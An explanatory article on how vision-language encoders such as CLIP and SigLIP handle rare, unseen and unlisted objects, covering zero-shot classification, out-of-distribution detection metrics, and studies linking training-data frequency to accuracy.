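# Recognising and flagging rare or unlisted objects with vision-language encoders

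## What does it mean for an object to be unfamiliar to a vision-language encoder?

A vision-language encoder is a pair of neural networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length, so a computer can measure how well the phrase fits the picture. A user supplies a list of class names, and the system returns the one that fits a new picture best. The best-known example is CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Google DeepMind released SigLIP 2 in 2025.

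People call an object "unfamiliar" when its class was rare in the training data, when its class was absent from that data, or when it is missing from the user's list of classes. These three cases lead to different failures.

### Training on pictures and captions

A neural network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with the text that went with it. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report that they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries. These included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They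 kept at most 20,000 pairs per query, which stopped common subjects from dominating the dataset but set no minimum for uncommon ones.

Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 picture-caption pairs. The image network turns each picture into an embedding, a vector scaled to length one, and the text network does the same for each caption. The computer then calculates the cosine similarity between every picture and every caption, which gives a square table of about a billion cells. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs, which lie on the table's diagonal, and lowers that of all the others.

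Suppose a batch contains three captioned pictures, of a bus, a dog and a teapot. The bus picture has a similarity to each of the three captions, and a formula given below converts these similarities into probabilities that add up to one. The loss for this picture is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its own caption, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The same calculation is done from each caption to the three pictures, and training lowers the average of the two losses. The networks learn what a bus is only from being told that each picture belongs with its own caption and not with the others. This is an imperfect assumption, since two pictures in a large batch may both show buses.

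In CLIP's training, every picture has its correct caption somewhere in the batch, so the right answer is never "none of these".

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which is trained to judge separately whether each image and text in a batch belong together, instead of making captions compete for an image. The model's probability that a pair matches is 1 / (1 + exp(−(t·s + b))), where s is the cosine similarity and t and b are learned along with the weights. Training starts with t = 10 and b = −10, so a pair with similarity 0 has an initial probability of about 0.00005, close to the real share of matching pairs in a large batch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept this loss and added others, including one for writing captions. Its training data came from WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images and 12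 billion alt-texts (the descriptions that web pages attach to images) in 109 languages.

### From captions to class names

Neither system learned to sort pictures into classes, but matching pictures with captions can do that job. The user writes a label list, say car, bus and bicycle, and puts each label into a sentence such as "a photo of a car". The text network embeds the sentences, the image network embeds the new picture, and the computer takes the cosine similarity between the picture and each sentence. A softmax then converts the similarities s₁, s₂, …, sₙ for the n labels into probabilities:

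p(k) = exp(sₖ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ))

The number τ is the temperature, and lowering it magnifies the differences between similarities. CLIP's training also adjusts τ, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01. The table below shows the calculation for two photographs at τ = 0.01, using invented but typical similarities.

| | car | bus | bicycle |
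|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a car: similarity | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Photo of a car: probability | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Photo of a cow: similarity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Photo of a cow: probability | 11.4% | 4.2% | 84.4% |

At τ = 1 the probabilities for the car photo would be 34%, 33% and 33%. The temperature τ affects how confident the answer looks, but not the order of the labels.

The wording of the sentence affects accuracy a little. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label, and a further 3.5 by averaging 80 such templates. A bare word can also be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the machine and the bird called "crane". Their best model named 76.2% of ImageNet's pictures correctly. Tschannen and colleagues report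 68.3% for CLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2 among models of one smaller size, and 85.0% for their largest model. All these tests include the correct label in the list the model chooses from.

Researchers call this procedure zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled example pictures from the task at hand. The term can mislead, because zero-shot learning in computer vision usually meant recognising categories absent from training, whereas Radford and colleagues use it for datasets the model was not trained on. Their encoder had very probably been trained on thousands of captioned pictures of cars before it was tested on recognising cars "zero-shot".

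### Rare, unseen and unlisted

A rare object belongs to a class that seldom appears in the pretraining data. A velomobile (a pedal tricycle with a closed shell) is probably one example. An unseen object belongs to a class that does not appear in that data, such as a new kind of vehicle first shown after the developers had finished collecting it. An unlisted object belongs to a class that is not on the user's label list, however often it appeared in pretraining. For example, a cow is unlisted if the list contains only car, bus and bicycle.

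An object can be missing from the list and still be common in the encoder's training data, as the cow is. The web has many captioned photos of cows, and an encoder trained on them will place a photo of a cow close to the words "a photo of a cow". Suppose that similarity is 0.28. If we add "cow" to the list in the table above, the cow photo gets its right name with a probability above 99.9%. The networks are the same as before, so the first answer, a bicycle, came from the missing label.

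The velomobile can fail in the opposite way. Even when a user has listed it, the encoder may confuse it with a bicycle or a small car because so few captioned examples shaped its embedding. Accuracy on rare classes therefore needs to be measured separately. An unseen object can also be on the list, since the text network produces an embedding for any string of letters. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, fed it random strings such as "braxl" as extra labels. The presence of a name on the list is therefore no evidence that the encoder has learned anything about the object it refers to. An object can also be both rare and unlisted, like the velomobile when the list has only cars, buses and bicycles.

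You can tell whether an object is unlisted by reading the list. It is much harder to establish whether it is rare or unseen, because that depends on hundreds of millions of training images. Radford and colleagues came close to showing that a class was unseen with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST's, and CLIP read only 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels. But digits are everywhere on the web, and CLIP did well on digitally rendered text, so MNIST is not a clear case of an unseen class. The training data had digits, but few that looked like MNIST's handwritten ones.

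### Why some name always comes out

The probabilities of a softmax add up to one over the labels on the list, even if every label fits badly, so the least bad label still takes the largest share. In the table, the best similarity for the cow (0.19) is lower than the worst similarity for the car (0.22), yet the softmax gives "bicycle" a probability of 84% for the cow. This happens because the softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. Subtracting 0.10 from all three similarities of the car photo would leave its probabilities unchanged, although every label would then fit much worse.

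SigLIP's yes-or-no probabilities do not have to add up to one, so in principle all of them could be low at once. However, *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that people who classify with SigLIP typically apply a softmax over the candidate classes, which makes the scores add up to one. Even with the separate probabilities, a program that picks the highest-scoring label will always report some label unless it has a rule for rejecting low scores.

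Miller and colleagues tested this by removing the correct label for each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, leaving 999 wrong ones, so that every answer was an error. They wanted to learn whether they could detect these errors by their low scores. With simple scores, they often could not. When they set a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the ordinary test, only about half of the accepted answers across both tests were correct. This held for all six encoders tested, including CLIP and SigLIP.

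In an older experiment, Radford and colleagues classified photographs of faces using a list that had labels for combinations of race and gender and several labels for animals and criminals, but none for children. Of the faces of children between three and nine, 35.0% received an animal or crime label. Adding "child" to the list reduced the share to 4.3%.

The restriction comes from a choice in CLIP's design. Radford and colleagues first tried a model that writes captions, which can produce phrases that nobody supplied, but they abandoned it because it learned far too slowly for the computing power it used. They acknowledge that CLIP is, as a result, "limited to choosing from only those concepts" that the user provides.

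### "Out of distribution" means off the list

Research on detecting unlisted objects is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, trace the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who asked in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) whether a program can tell that a picture comes from a different distribution than the training data. Image classifiers at that time had labels for exactly the classes in their training data, so for a network trained on pictures of ten classes, anything else was both new to it and off its list.

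An object can be missing from the user's list of classes even if a vision-language encoder saw it in pretraining, so researchers had to choose which of the two defines "out of distribution", and they chose the list. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, define the known classes as those of the user's task, not those of pretraining, and "out of distribution" as anything outside them. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, explain that the older definition no longer works because CLIP has learned from so much data that whether an object is on the list is unrelated to what was in the pretraining data or how well the encoder handles the object. Miller and colleagues redefine the related term "open-set" in the same way.

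This definition is sensible, and probably the only one that a user can apply without access to the developers' data. But it means that a photo of a cow goes from out of distribution to in distribution when someone adds "cow" to the list. The name can also mislead, because a method can do well at OOD detection in this sense by rejecting unlisted objects, most of which may be ordinary things from the encoder's pretraining data. That doesn't show whether it would do as well with objects that are also rare or unseen. The term is also still used in its older sense. When Radford and colleagues call MNIST "truly out-of-distribution" for CLIP, they mean relative to its training data.

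In the label-based sense, researchers call an unlisted object near out-of-distribution (OOD) if it resembles a listed class and far OOD if it does not. If the list includes dogs, a wolf is near OOD and a close-up of a brick wall is far OOD.

### Naming, flagging and judging danger

A detector for unlisted objects computes a score for each picture before it is labelled. A high score means the object is probably on the list. If the score reaches a threshold, the detector accepts the picture, which then gets the best-fitting label. Otherwise, the detector reports the picture as unknown.

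Li and colleagues motivate the field with a self-driving car that should warn its driver of an unidentified obstacle instead of taking it for an ordinary object. Flagging unlisted objects overlaps only partly with detecting hazards, however. A plastic bag drifting across the road may be unlisted and harmless. A car coming towards the camera in the wrong lane is listed and gets its correct name with high confidence, but it may kill someone. The cow is unlisted and dangerous, so a flag would help, but it would carry no information about the danger because neither the softmax nor the accept-or-reject rule represents harm. A system meant to judge danger needs something more, such as a set of captions about danger or a model of what the objects are about to do.

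### Measuring how well a detector flags

The two most common measures in the literature are FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of unlisted pictures that a detector wrongly accepts as known when its threshold accepts 95% of the listed pictures, so lower is better. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random listed picture gets a higher score than a random unlisted one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

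Suppose a detector with the list "car, bus, bicycle" has scored ten pictures. Five show listed vehicles and scored 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.62; the picture that scored 0.62 shows a bus in fog. The other five show unlisted things: a cow (0.85), a mattress (0.66), a sofa (0.55), a deer (0.40) and a ladder (0.30).

FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts at least 95% of the vehicles. With only five vehicles, all of them must pass, so the threshold is 0.62, the score of the foggy bus. The cow and the mattress also score above 0.62, so two of the five unlisted objects pass as vehicles and FPR95 is 40%.

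AUROC here is the share of the 25 pairings of a vehicle with an unlisted object in which the vehicle scores higher. The two highest-scoring vehicles score above all five unlisted objects, the next two score above all but the cow, and the bus in fog scores above all but the cow and the mattress. That makes 21 of 25 pairings, or 84%.

FPR95 and AUROC can change by different amounts. If the bus had stood in sunshine and scored 0.82, the threshold could rise to 0.80 and only the cow would pass it. FPR95 would drop from 40% to 20%, while AUROC would rise from 84% to 88%. The changes differ because FPR95 depends heavily on the few listed pictures with the lowest scores, while AUROC averages over all the listed pictures.

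FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". The usual convention counts listed pictures as the positives, so a false positive is an unlisted object that the detector took for a known one, such as a cow classed as a vehicle. Readers used to smoke alarms or medical tests may take it to mean a false alarm, which here would be a vehicle flagged as unknown. FPR95 doesn't measure false alarms, because the choice of threshold fixes them at about 5% of listed pictures.

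*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) already used this convention, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) repeats it almost word for word. Specialists still make mistakes with it. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) correctly defines the figure as the share of unlisted samples that a detector takes for known ones, but wrongly describes it as a measure of "false alarms".

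Some papers reverse the convention. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats unlisted samples as positives, so a false positive is a known object wrongly flagged as unlisted. For the ten pictures, this raises the false positive rate from 40% to 60%, because the threshold must go above 0.85 to catch every unlisted object, including the cow, and three of the five vehicles then fall below it. AUROC is the same under either convention. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, mixes the two conventions. It treats unlisted samples as positives but sets the threshold so that the detector handles 95% of the known data correctly. Under those definitions, the false positive rate would always be 5%, so the reported figure is presumably the share of unlisted samples that the detector misses.

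## How well do the encoders name rare objects?

On average, vision-language encoders name rare objects less accurately than common ones, even when the right label is on the list, but the gap varies a lot between encoders. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested 40 encoders on ImageNet and on a set of rare classes. One of the smaller versions of CLIP correctly named 68% of the ImageNet pictures and 38% of the pictures of rare classes, while the best encoder tested reached 83% and 72%. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from rarity itself, because rare classes also tend to have close lookalikes and names that few people write in captions.

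### Counting a concept in the training data

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether an encoder's accuracy on a concept depends on how often that concept appeared in training. They needed encoders with public training data, so they used ten CLIP models trained on four collections of 3 million to 400 million picture-caption pairs. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing test sets. Many are names of things, such as "goldfish", but some are scenes or activities, such as "abbey" and "brushing teeth".

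A program reduced the words in every caption to their dictionary form and recorded which captions contained which words. A caption matched a concept if it contained every word of the concept's name, in any order, so "a letter beside a tin opener" would match "letter opener". To tag the images, the researchers used a network called RAM++ and gave it a short description of each concept written by GPT-4. They accepted only tags with a probability above 0.7. An image-caption pair counted towards a concept's frequency only if both the image and the caption matched.

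They required both because captions often describe something other than what is in the picture. In LAION-400M, the largest collection, the picture and caption had no concept in common in 5% of pairs. In YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr, the figure was 36%. When the researchers checked 200 pairs from each collection themselves, they judged 7% of the LAION-400M pairs and 40.5% of the YFCC-15M pairs to be mismatched.

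The counts are rough. The high threshold avoids false matches but misses real ones, and RAM++ presumably misses more of them for rare concepts, since it is a trained network too. But the ranking of concepts is fairly stable. Counts in different collections correlate at between 0.63 and 0.97, although the collections differ greatly in size and in how people assembled them. An object that is rare in one large sample of the web is therefore probably rare in others, including the private collections behind CLIP and SigLIP. In every collection counted, over two thirds of the concepts have counts that are almost negligible next to the size of the collection.

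### Accuracy against the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts with similar counts and averaged the encoder's accuracy within each group. Every time the count rose tenfold, accuracy rose by roughly the same number of percentage points. This is a log-linear relation:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f)

Here f is the number of matching pairs, and b is the gain from having ten times as many pairs. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for four of the encoders. ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are image network designs, of which ViT-L/14 is the largest.

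| Training data and network | f = 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

The amount of data needed for a given gain in accuracy depends on b, the number of points gained each time the pair count grows tenfold. In the bottom row, accuracy rises by 17.8 points between the 1–10 group and the 1,000–10,000 group. The count grows about a thousandfold, or tenfold three times, so b is about 5.9. Gaining ten more points then takes 10^(10/5.9), or about 50, times as many pairs. A class with 200 pairs would need 10,000 to gain ten points and 500,000 to gain another ten. Doubling the pairs would add only 1.8 points. The phrase "exponential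 data" in the paper's title refers to this pattern, in which each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the data by the same factor.

This arithmetic is only a guide, because the line is not quite straight. For ViT-L/14, the first factor of ten adds 3.6 points and the last adds 9.0. More importantly, the groups contain different classes. The table compares goldfish with some rarer fish, and doesn't show how results for the rarer fish would change if the web had more pictures of it.

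The number of matching pairs does not determine accuracy on its own either. In the table, ViT-B/16 reaches 26% on classes with one to ten matching pairs when trained on CC-12M, and 52% when trained on LAION-400M. One possible reason is that an encoder learns something about a rare bird from pictures of common birds, of which LAION-400M has many more. The counting may also have missed more pairs in LAION-400M, and the two groups of classes are not the same.

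The column for f = 0 has the same problem. ViT-L/14 scores 60.4% on concepts with a count of zero, slightly more than on those with one to ten pairs. Udandarao and colleagues write that zero-count concepts do significantly worse than all others, which is true of the smaller collections but not of this one. They leave these concepts out of their main analysis because the counting misses too many real examples, so 60.4% can't be taken as the accuracy on unseen objects.

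Accuracy might also rise with frequency for another reason, for example because common classes have more training pictures that nearly duplicate the test pictures. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million pairs most similar to test pictures from a LAION collection of 200 million, and tested an encoder trained on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy was much lower, but it still rose with the logarithm of frequency. The same pattern held for an encoder trained on 30 million artificial pictures and captions with a different mix of concepts, and in tests with other prompt wordings and two altered training methods. The line bends down only among the most frequent concepts in the two smallest collections. The researchers suspect this is due to ambiguous names, such as "watch", and very broad ones, such as "dog".

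None of these checks holds constant how hard a class is to tell from its neighbours.

### A test made of rare classes

Udandarao and colleagues then built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the least frequent of their 4,029 concepts. They collected 130,000 photographs from Flickr and two search engines, all from after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data. They removed duplicates and the pictures least like the rest, then checked the labels by hand, so poor photographs are unlikely to explain low scores.

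Half of the classes have fewer than 98 matching pairs in LAION-400M. These include eggnog, ladle, guillotine, Tibetan mastiff, Cassin's finch and Airbus A310. The paper states that the test leaves out concepts with a count of zero, but it lists the red-necked grebe with a count of zero.

The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the 40 encoders. WebLI is the dataset SigLIP was trained on, and SO400M is one of the SigLIP network designs.

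| Training data | Network | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP data | ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 37.9 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 45.3 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | 72.7 | 46.6 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | ViT-L/14 | 76.2 | 52.8 |
| DataComp | ViT-L/14 | 79.2 | 63.0 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 80.1 | 63.5 |
| WebLI | SO400M | 83.4 | 67.3 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H/14 | 83.4 | 71.9 |

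The paper's text gives the drop from ImageNet as up to 20 points, but its results include larger drops. CLIP's ViT-L/14 loses 30 points, and an encoder trained on the CommonPool collection loses 37. The encoders score lower even though they choose from only 290 labels, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, which should make the test easier.

Better encoders lose less accuracy on rare classes. Each additional point on ImageNet goes with about 1.6 more points on Let It Wag! among the larger networks. The choice of training data matters as much as size. ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp nearly equals ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B, even though ViT-bigG/14 has six times as many weights. The last two encoders in the table have the same ImageNet score but differ by 4.6 points on the rare classes.

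That difference makes it risky to infer a newer encoder's accuracy on rare classes from its average accuracy. Tschannen and colleagues compare SigLIP 2 with SigLIP by average accuracy over whole test sets. For ViT-B/16 at the lowest resolution, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% with SigLIP to 78.2% with SigLIP 2. The trend among the larger networks would suggest a gain of about three points on Let It Wag!, but the scatter around that trend is larger than the predicted gain.

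### Rarity or resemblance?

Many classes in Let It Wag! are bird species, dog breeds, snakes or airliner models. These have close lookalikes, and few people would caption a photo of a propeller plane with its exact model, such as "DHC-8-300". Low scores on these classes may therefore have little to do with the number of training pictures.

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) counted how many captions in YFCC-15M mention each ImageNet class and found 29 classes with fewer than ten mentions. A CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M still named at least half of the test pictures correctly for 12 of these classes. It correctly named 72% of the pictures of potter's wheels and 6% of those of curly-coated retrievers, though each class appeared in only one caption. It also correctly named 48% of the pictures of the kuvasz, a large white sheepdog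 that appeared in no captions.

ImageNet has several other retrievers but nothing that looks much like a potter's wheel, so resemblance could plausibly explain the difference between those two classes. The average over the 29 classes is 48%, compared with 32% to 38% on ImageNet as a whole for the three YFCC-15M encoders that Udandarao and colleagues tested. The figures may come from different networks, and the count may have missed some captions, but encoders could clearly still succeed on a class with almost no captions.

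Wen and colleagues also examined where the classes with the worst accuracy lie among the embeddings. In encoders trained on 12 to 15 million image-text pairs, these classes were hard to separate from most others. In encoders trained on 400 million pairs or more, they were well separated from all but a few nearest neighbours. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which more training data will not separate.

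Across 41 public encoders, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on a class depends less on the class's frequency than it does in ordinary classifiers, and that the dependence weakens as the training collection grows. This seems to contradict the log-linear relation reported by Udandarao and colleagues, but the two studies treat their data differently. Udandarao and colleagues average over groups of concepts, which removes most of the scatter between individual classes. Wen and colleagues rank classes individually, which keeps it. When they too average over groups, rare classes do worse than common ones, with a wide spread. So rarity lowers accuracy on average but poorly predicts an encoder's accuracy on any one class.

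Even in large encoders, accuracy still followed frequency for bird and flower species and for types of land in satellite images. Wen and colleagues suggest that such pictures are uncommon on the web and too different from other images there to benefit from them. Their results rely on simple word matching, but except for one set of textures, the counts agree closely with those of Parashar and colleagues, who used language models to find synonyms and interpret captions.

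### Changing the frequency and keeping the classes

A more direct way to separate rarity from resemblance is to change how often an encoder trains on a class while keeping its name and lookalikes the same. Wen and colleagues did this on a small scale with about 450,000 captioned ImageNet pictures. When they cut some classes to one training picture or none, CLIP models trained from scratch failed on those classes. Models did far better on them when they used a frozen text network from a fully trained CLIP, which had already learned how the names of those classes relate to other names.

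Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, worked with far more data. They grouped training pictures by visual similarity into 50,000 clusters, which typically gather one kind of scene or object, such as tennis or the sea. In one collection some clusters held more than a million pictures and others fewer than a thousand. Each pass through the data then draws Sᵢ pictures from cluster i:

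Sᵢ = T · cᵢ^α / (c₁^α + c₂^α + … + c_N^α)

Here cᵢ is the size of cluster i, N the number of clusters and T the total number of pictures in the pass. With α = 1, every picture has the same chance of selection, and with α = 0, every cluster contributes the same number of pictures. The researchers chose α = 0.2, at which a cluster a thousand times larger than another supplies only four times as many pictures. Pictures from small clusters are repeated to fill each cluster's quota.

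Their fairest comparison is with a model that trained on a new random half of the same collection in every pass. That model scored 36.2% on Let It Wag! and 66.2% on ImageNet. With α = 0.2 and the same number of training examples, the scores were 46.5% and 69.2%. The rare classes gained about ten points without any new pictures, which is good evidence that frequency itself has an effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the clusters are based on appearance rather than names, and training more on unusual-looking pictures may help in ways that have little to do with the particular classes in the test.

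In short trial runs, accuracy on Let It Wag! was 20.2% at α = 0.2, slightly higher than the 19.5% at complete equality (α = 0) and well above the 13.4% with random selection. Compared with training on one fixed random half of the data, rebalancing raised accuracy on 200 bird species from 50.7% to 65.2%, but on aircraft models only from 10.1% to 14.2%, and it lowered accuracy on car models from 83.7% to 74.7%.

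After longer training, Liang and colleagues' method reached 52.0% on Let It Wag! with ViT-B/16, using about 3% of the computing time of OpenAI's CLIP, which scored 37.9% with the same network. Udandarao and colleagues report an even higher score, 56.6%, for an encoder of this size trained on similarly filtered data.

### Captions and company

An object can be common in pictures but rare in captions, because people seldom write down what they take for granted. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) tests two encoders trained on LAION-400M on such concepts, including camera angles, weather and textures. The encoders generally scored higher on groups of concepts that appear more often in captions, and much worse on several of the groups that seldom appear. Because the comparison is between different groups, some may have scored lower because they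 are harder to recognise.

The other things in the picture matter too. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a test with artificial images that show an object from an ImageNet class together with something else. The researchers described each pair by its pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )

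Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of captions that mention each concept, and p(x, y) is the share that mention both. Dividing by p(x)p(y) corrects for how common each concept is. PMI is high for a teapot with a cup and low for a teapot with a tractor. CLIP's accuracy at naming the ImageNet object correlated with PMI at 0.99, and was 18 points higher on images with usual combinations than on those with unusual ones. An encoder that recognises cows and motorways well may therefore be worse at naming a cow on a motorway.

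*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on real images that combine objects never seen together in its training data. How often the individual objects appeared in pretraining predicted how well CLIP matched these images with their texts. This held consistently across networks and training sets of different sizes.

### Does more data close the gap?

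CLIP's training partly protects rare classes from competition with common ones. An ordinary classifier chooses among all its classes at every training step, so the common ones constantly compete with the rare ones. CLIP only has to pick the right caption from those in the batch. Wen and colleagues estimate that a batch of 1,024 pairs from their ImageNet data contains about 600 of the 1,000 classes, and a batch from the web covers a far smaller share of what the web contains. They tested the idea by training an ordinary classifier to choose among a small random selection of classes at each step. Its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on equally plain captions. More descriptive captions further reduced CLIP's dependence on class frequency.

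In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. The smaller collections are random samples of the largest, so going from 10 to 100 billion pairs multiplies the expected number of examples of every concept by ten. For the largest network, that increase raised zero-shot accuracy from 74.4% to 75.1% on ImageNet, from 51.4% to 52.6% on Dollar Street (photographs of household items from around the world), and from 59.9% to 61.2% on a set of landmarks.

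The larger gains on "long-tail concepts" highlighted in the paper's summary come mostly from a different task, in which the model must tell where a picture was taken after learning from ten examples per place. On Dollar Street, accuracy on this task rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. Ten times the data improved accuracy at naming things by about one point, well short of the six points per tenfold increase in the LAION-400M results above.

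One reason may be that all the models trained on the same total of 100 billion examples. The model with 10 billion pairs went through them ten times, so the model with the larger collection saw more varied pictures of a rare object but did not see the object more often. Liang and colleagues instead trained more on the same pictures, and gained ten points. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies use different tests and a collection of 10 billion pairs may already contain enough examples of most objects.

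Careful data selection seems to improve the naming of rare objects more efficiently than adding more data. MetaCLIP-400M limits the number of pairs for each entry in a long list of concepts, much as OpenAI did for CLIP. With ViT-L/14 it scores 52.8% on Let It Wag!, against 46.6% for the equally large LAION-400M. However, Wang and colleagues found that keeping only pictures that an existing CLIP model considers well captioned makes the data less culturally diverse, even at 100 billion examples. This is compatible with the best encoder on Let It Wag! having used filtered data, because the benchmark's classes come from standard English-language test sets, and a filter can keep pictures of the Kentucky warbler while discarding those of a kitchen tool that only people in one region photograph.

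### Encoders for species

Biology has the most extensive tests of rare classes, as well as purpose-built encoders. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style encoder on 214 million pictures of organisms from about 952,000 taxa (species and other biological groups). The captions contain scientific and common names and the organism's place in the tree of life. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent. BioCLIP is an earlier, smaller encoder of the same kind, trained on less data.

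| Test | Guessing | CLIP | SigLIP | BioCLIP | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare Species | 0.3 | 35.2 | 47.6 | 37.1 | 76.8 |
| Fungi | 4.0 | 7.6 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 83.8 |
| Insects | 1.0 | 9.0 | 27.3 | 34.9 | 55.3 |
| Camera traps | 3.5 | 29.5 | 33.7 | 31.7 | 53.9 |
| North American birds | 0.2 | 66.5 | 61.7 | 58.8 | 74.9 |
| Plankton | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 3.9 |

CLIP does fairly well on North American birds, which many people photograph and label, but hardly better than guessing on fungi. BioCLIP 2 is more than twice as accurate as BioCLIP on fungi, and its training data includes 55,085 fungal taxa, compared with BioCLIP's 14,793. All three models are close to guessing on plankton.

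However, a species that is rare in the wild is not necessarily rare in the training data. BioCLIP 2's training data includes 77.1% of the species that conservationists list as threatened. Gu and colleagues removed copies of the test pictures, but other pictures of the same species may well remain. The rise from 47.6% to 76.8% on Rare Species is therefore better evidence of the effect of collecting many pictures of neglected classes than of how well an encoder performs without them.

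Training an encoder on captions that describe an organism's appearance, and not only on its name, also helps. The encoder in *BioCAP* (2025), which was trained this way, beat BioCLIP by 7.1 points on Rare Species and by 23.5 points on fungi.

Two studies from 2026 have tried BioCLIP 2 on other collections. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, BioCLIP 2 had an average accuracy per species of 84.3%, against 72.3% for CLIP. Averaging per species prevents high accuracy on a few common animals from hiding failures on the others. Both figures are far above those for camera traps in the table, possibly because the label lists differ.

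*ShellfishNet* (2026) tests models on pictures of marine molluscs. BioCLIP 2 named 88.0% of the pictures correctly with no further training, while the best of 23 models trained on the test's own example pictures averaged 84.4%. But many of the test pictures come from sources that also supplied BioCLIP 2's training data, and nobody can check from the published records whether the same pictures or species appear in both.

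## Is it the picture or the name that fails?

Wen and colleagues found that two equally rare classes can fare very differently. When an encoder gets an object wrong, the object may have a poor image embedding, its name may have a poor text embedding, or both embeddings may be sensible but poorly aligned with each other. These faults need different repairs. For example, if the image network gives bollards and fire hydrants nearly the same embedding, no change to the word "bollard" will help the encoder tell them apart.

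### What has to go right

A linear classifier has a vector of weights wₖ for each class k. It scores each class by the dot product wₖ·x, where x is the image embedding, and picks the class with the highest score. For vectors of length one, this score is the cosine similarity, so a zero-shot classifier is a linear classifier whose weights are the text embeddings of the labels. It can name a rare object correctly only if some weight vector separates the object's pictures from those of other classes and the text embedding of the name lies close to such a vector.

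Sometimes the image embeddings seem to offer no such vector. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) describes a test of CLIP's ability to judge students' engagement from 300 video frames. The image embeddings clustered by the student's identity and appearance, and every cluster mixed all four levels of engagement. With each of three caption wordings, the correct caption was not the best match for any of the four levels. This suggests that the image embeddings are at fault, though a linear classifier might still find a pattern too weak to show up in the clusters.

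*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that a small change in wording can move a text embedding across the boundary between two classes even when the meaning stays the same.

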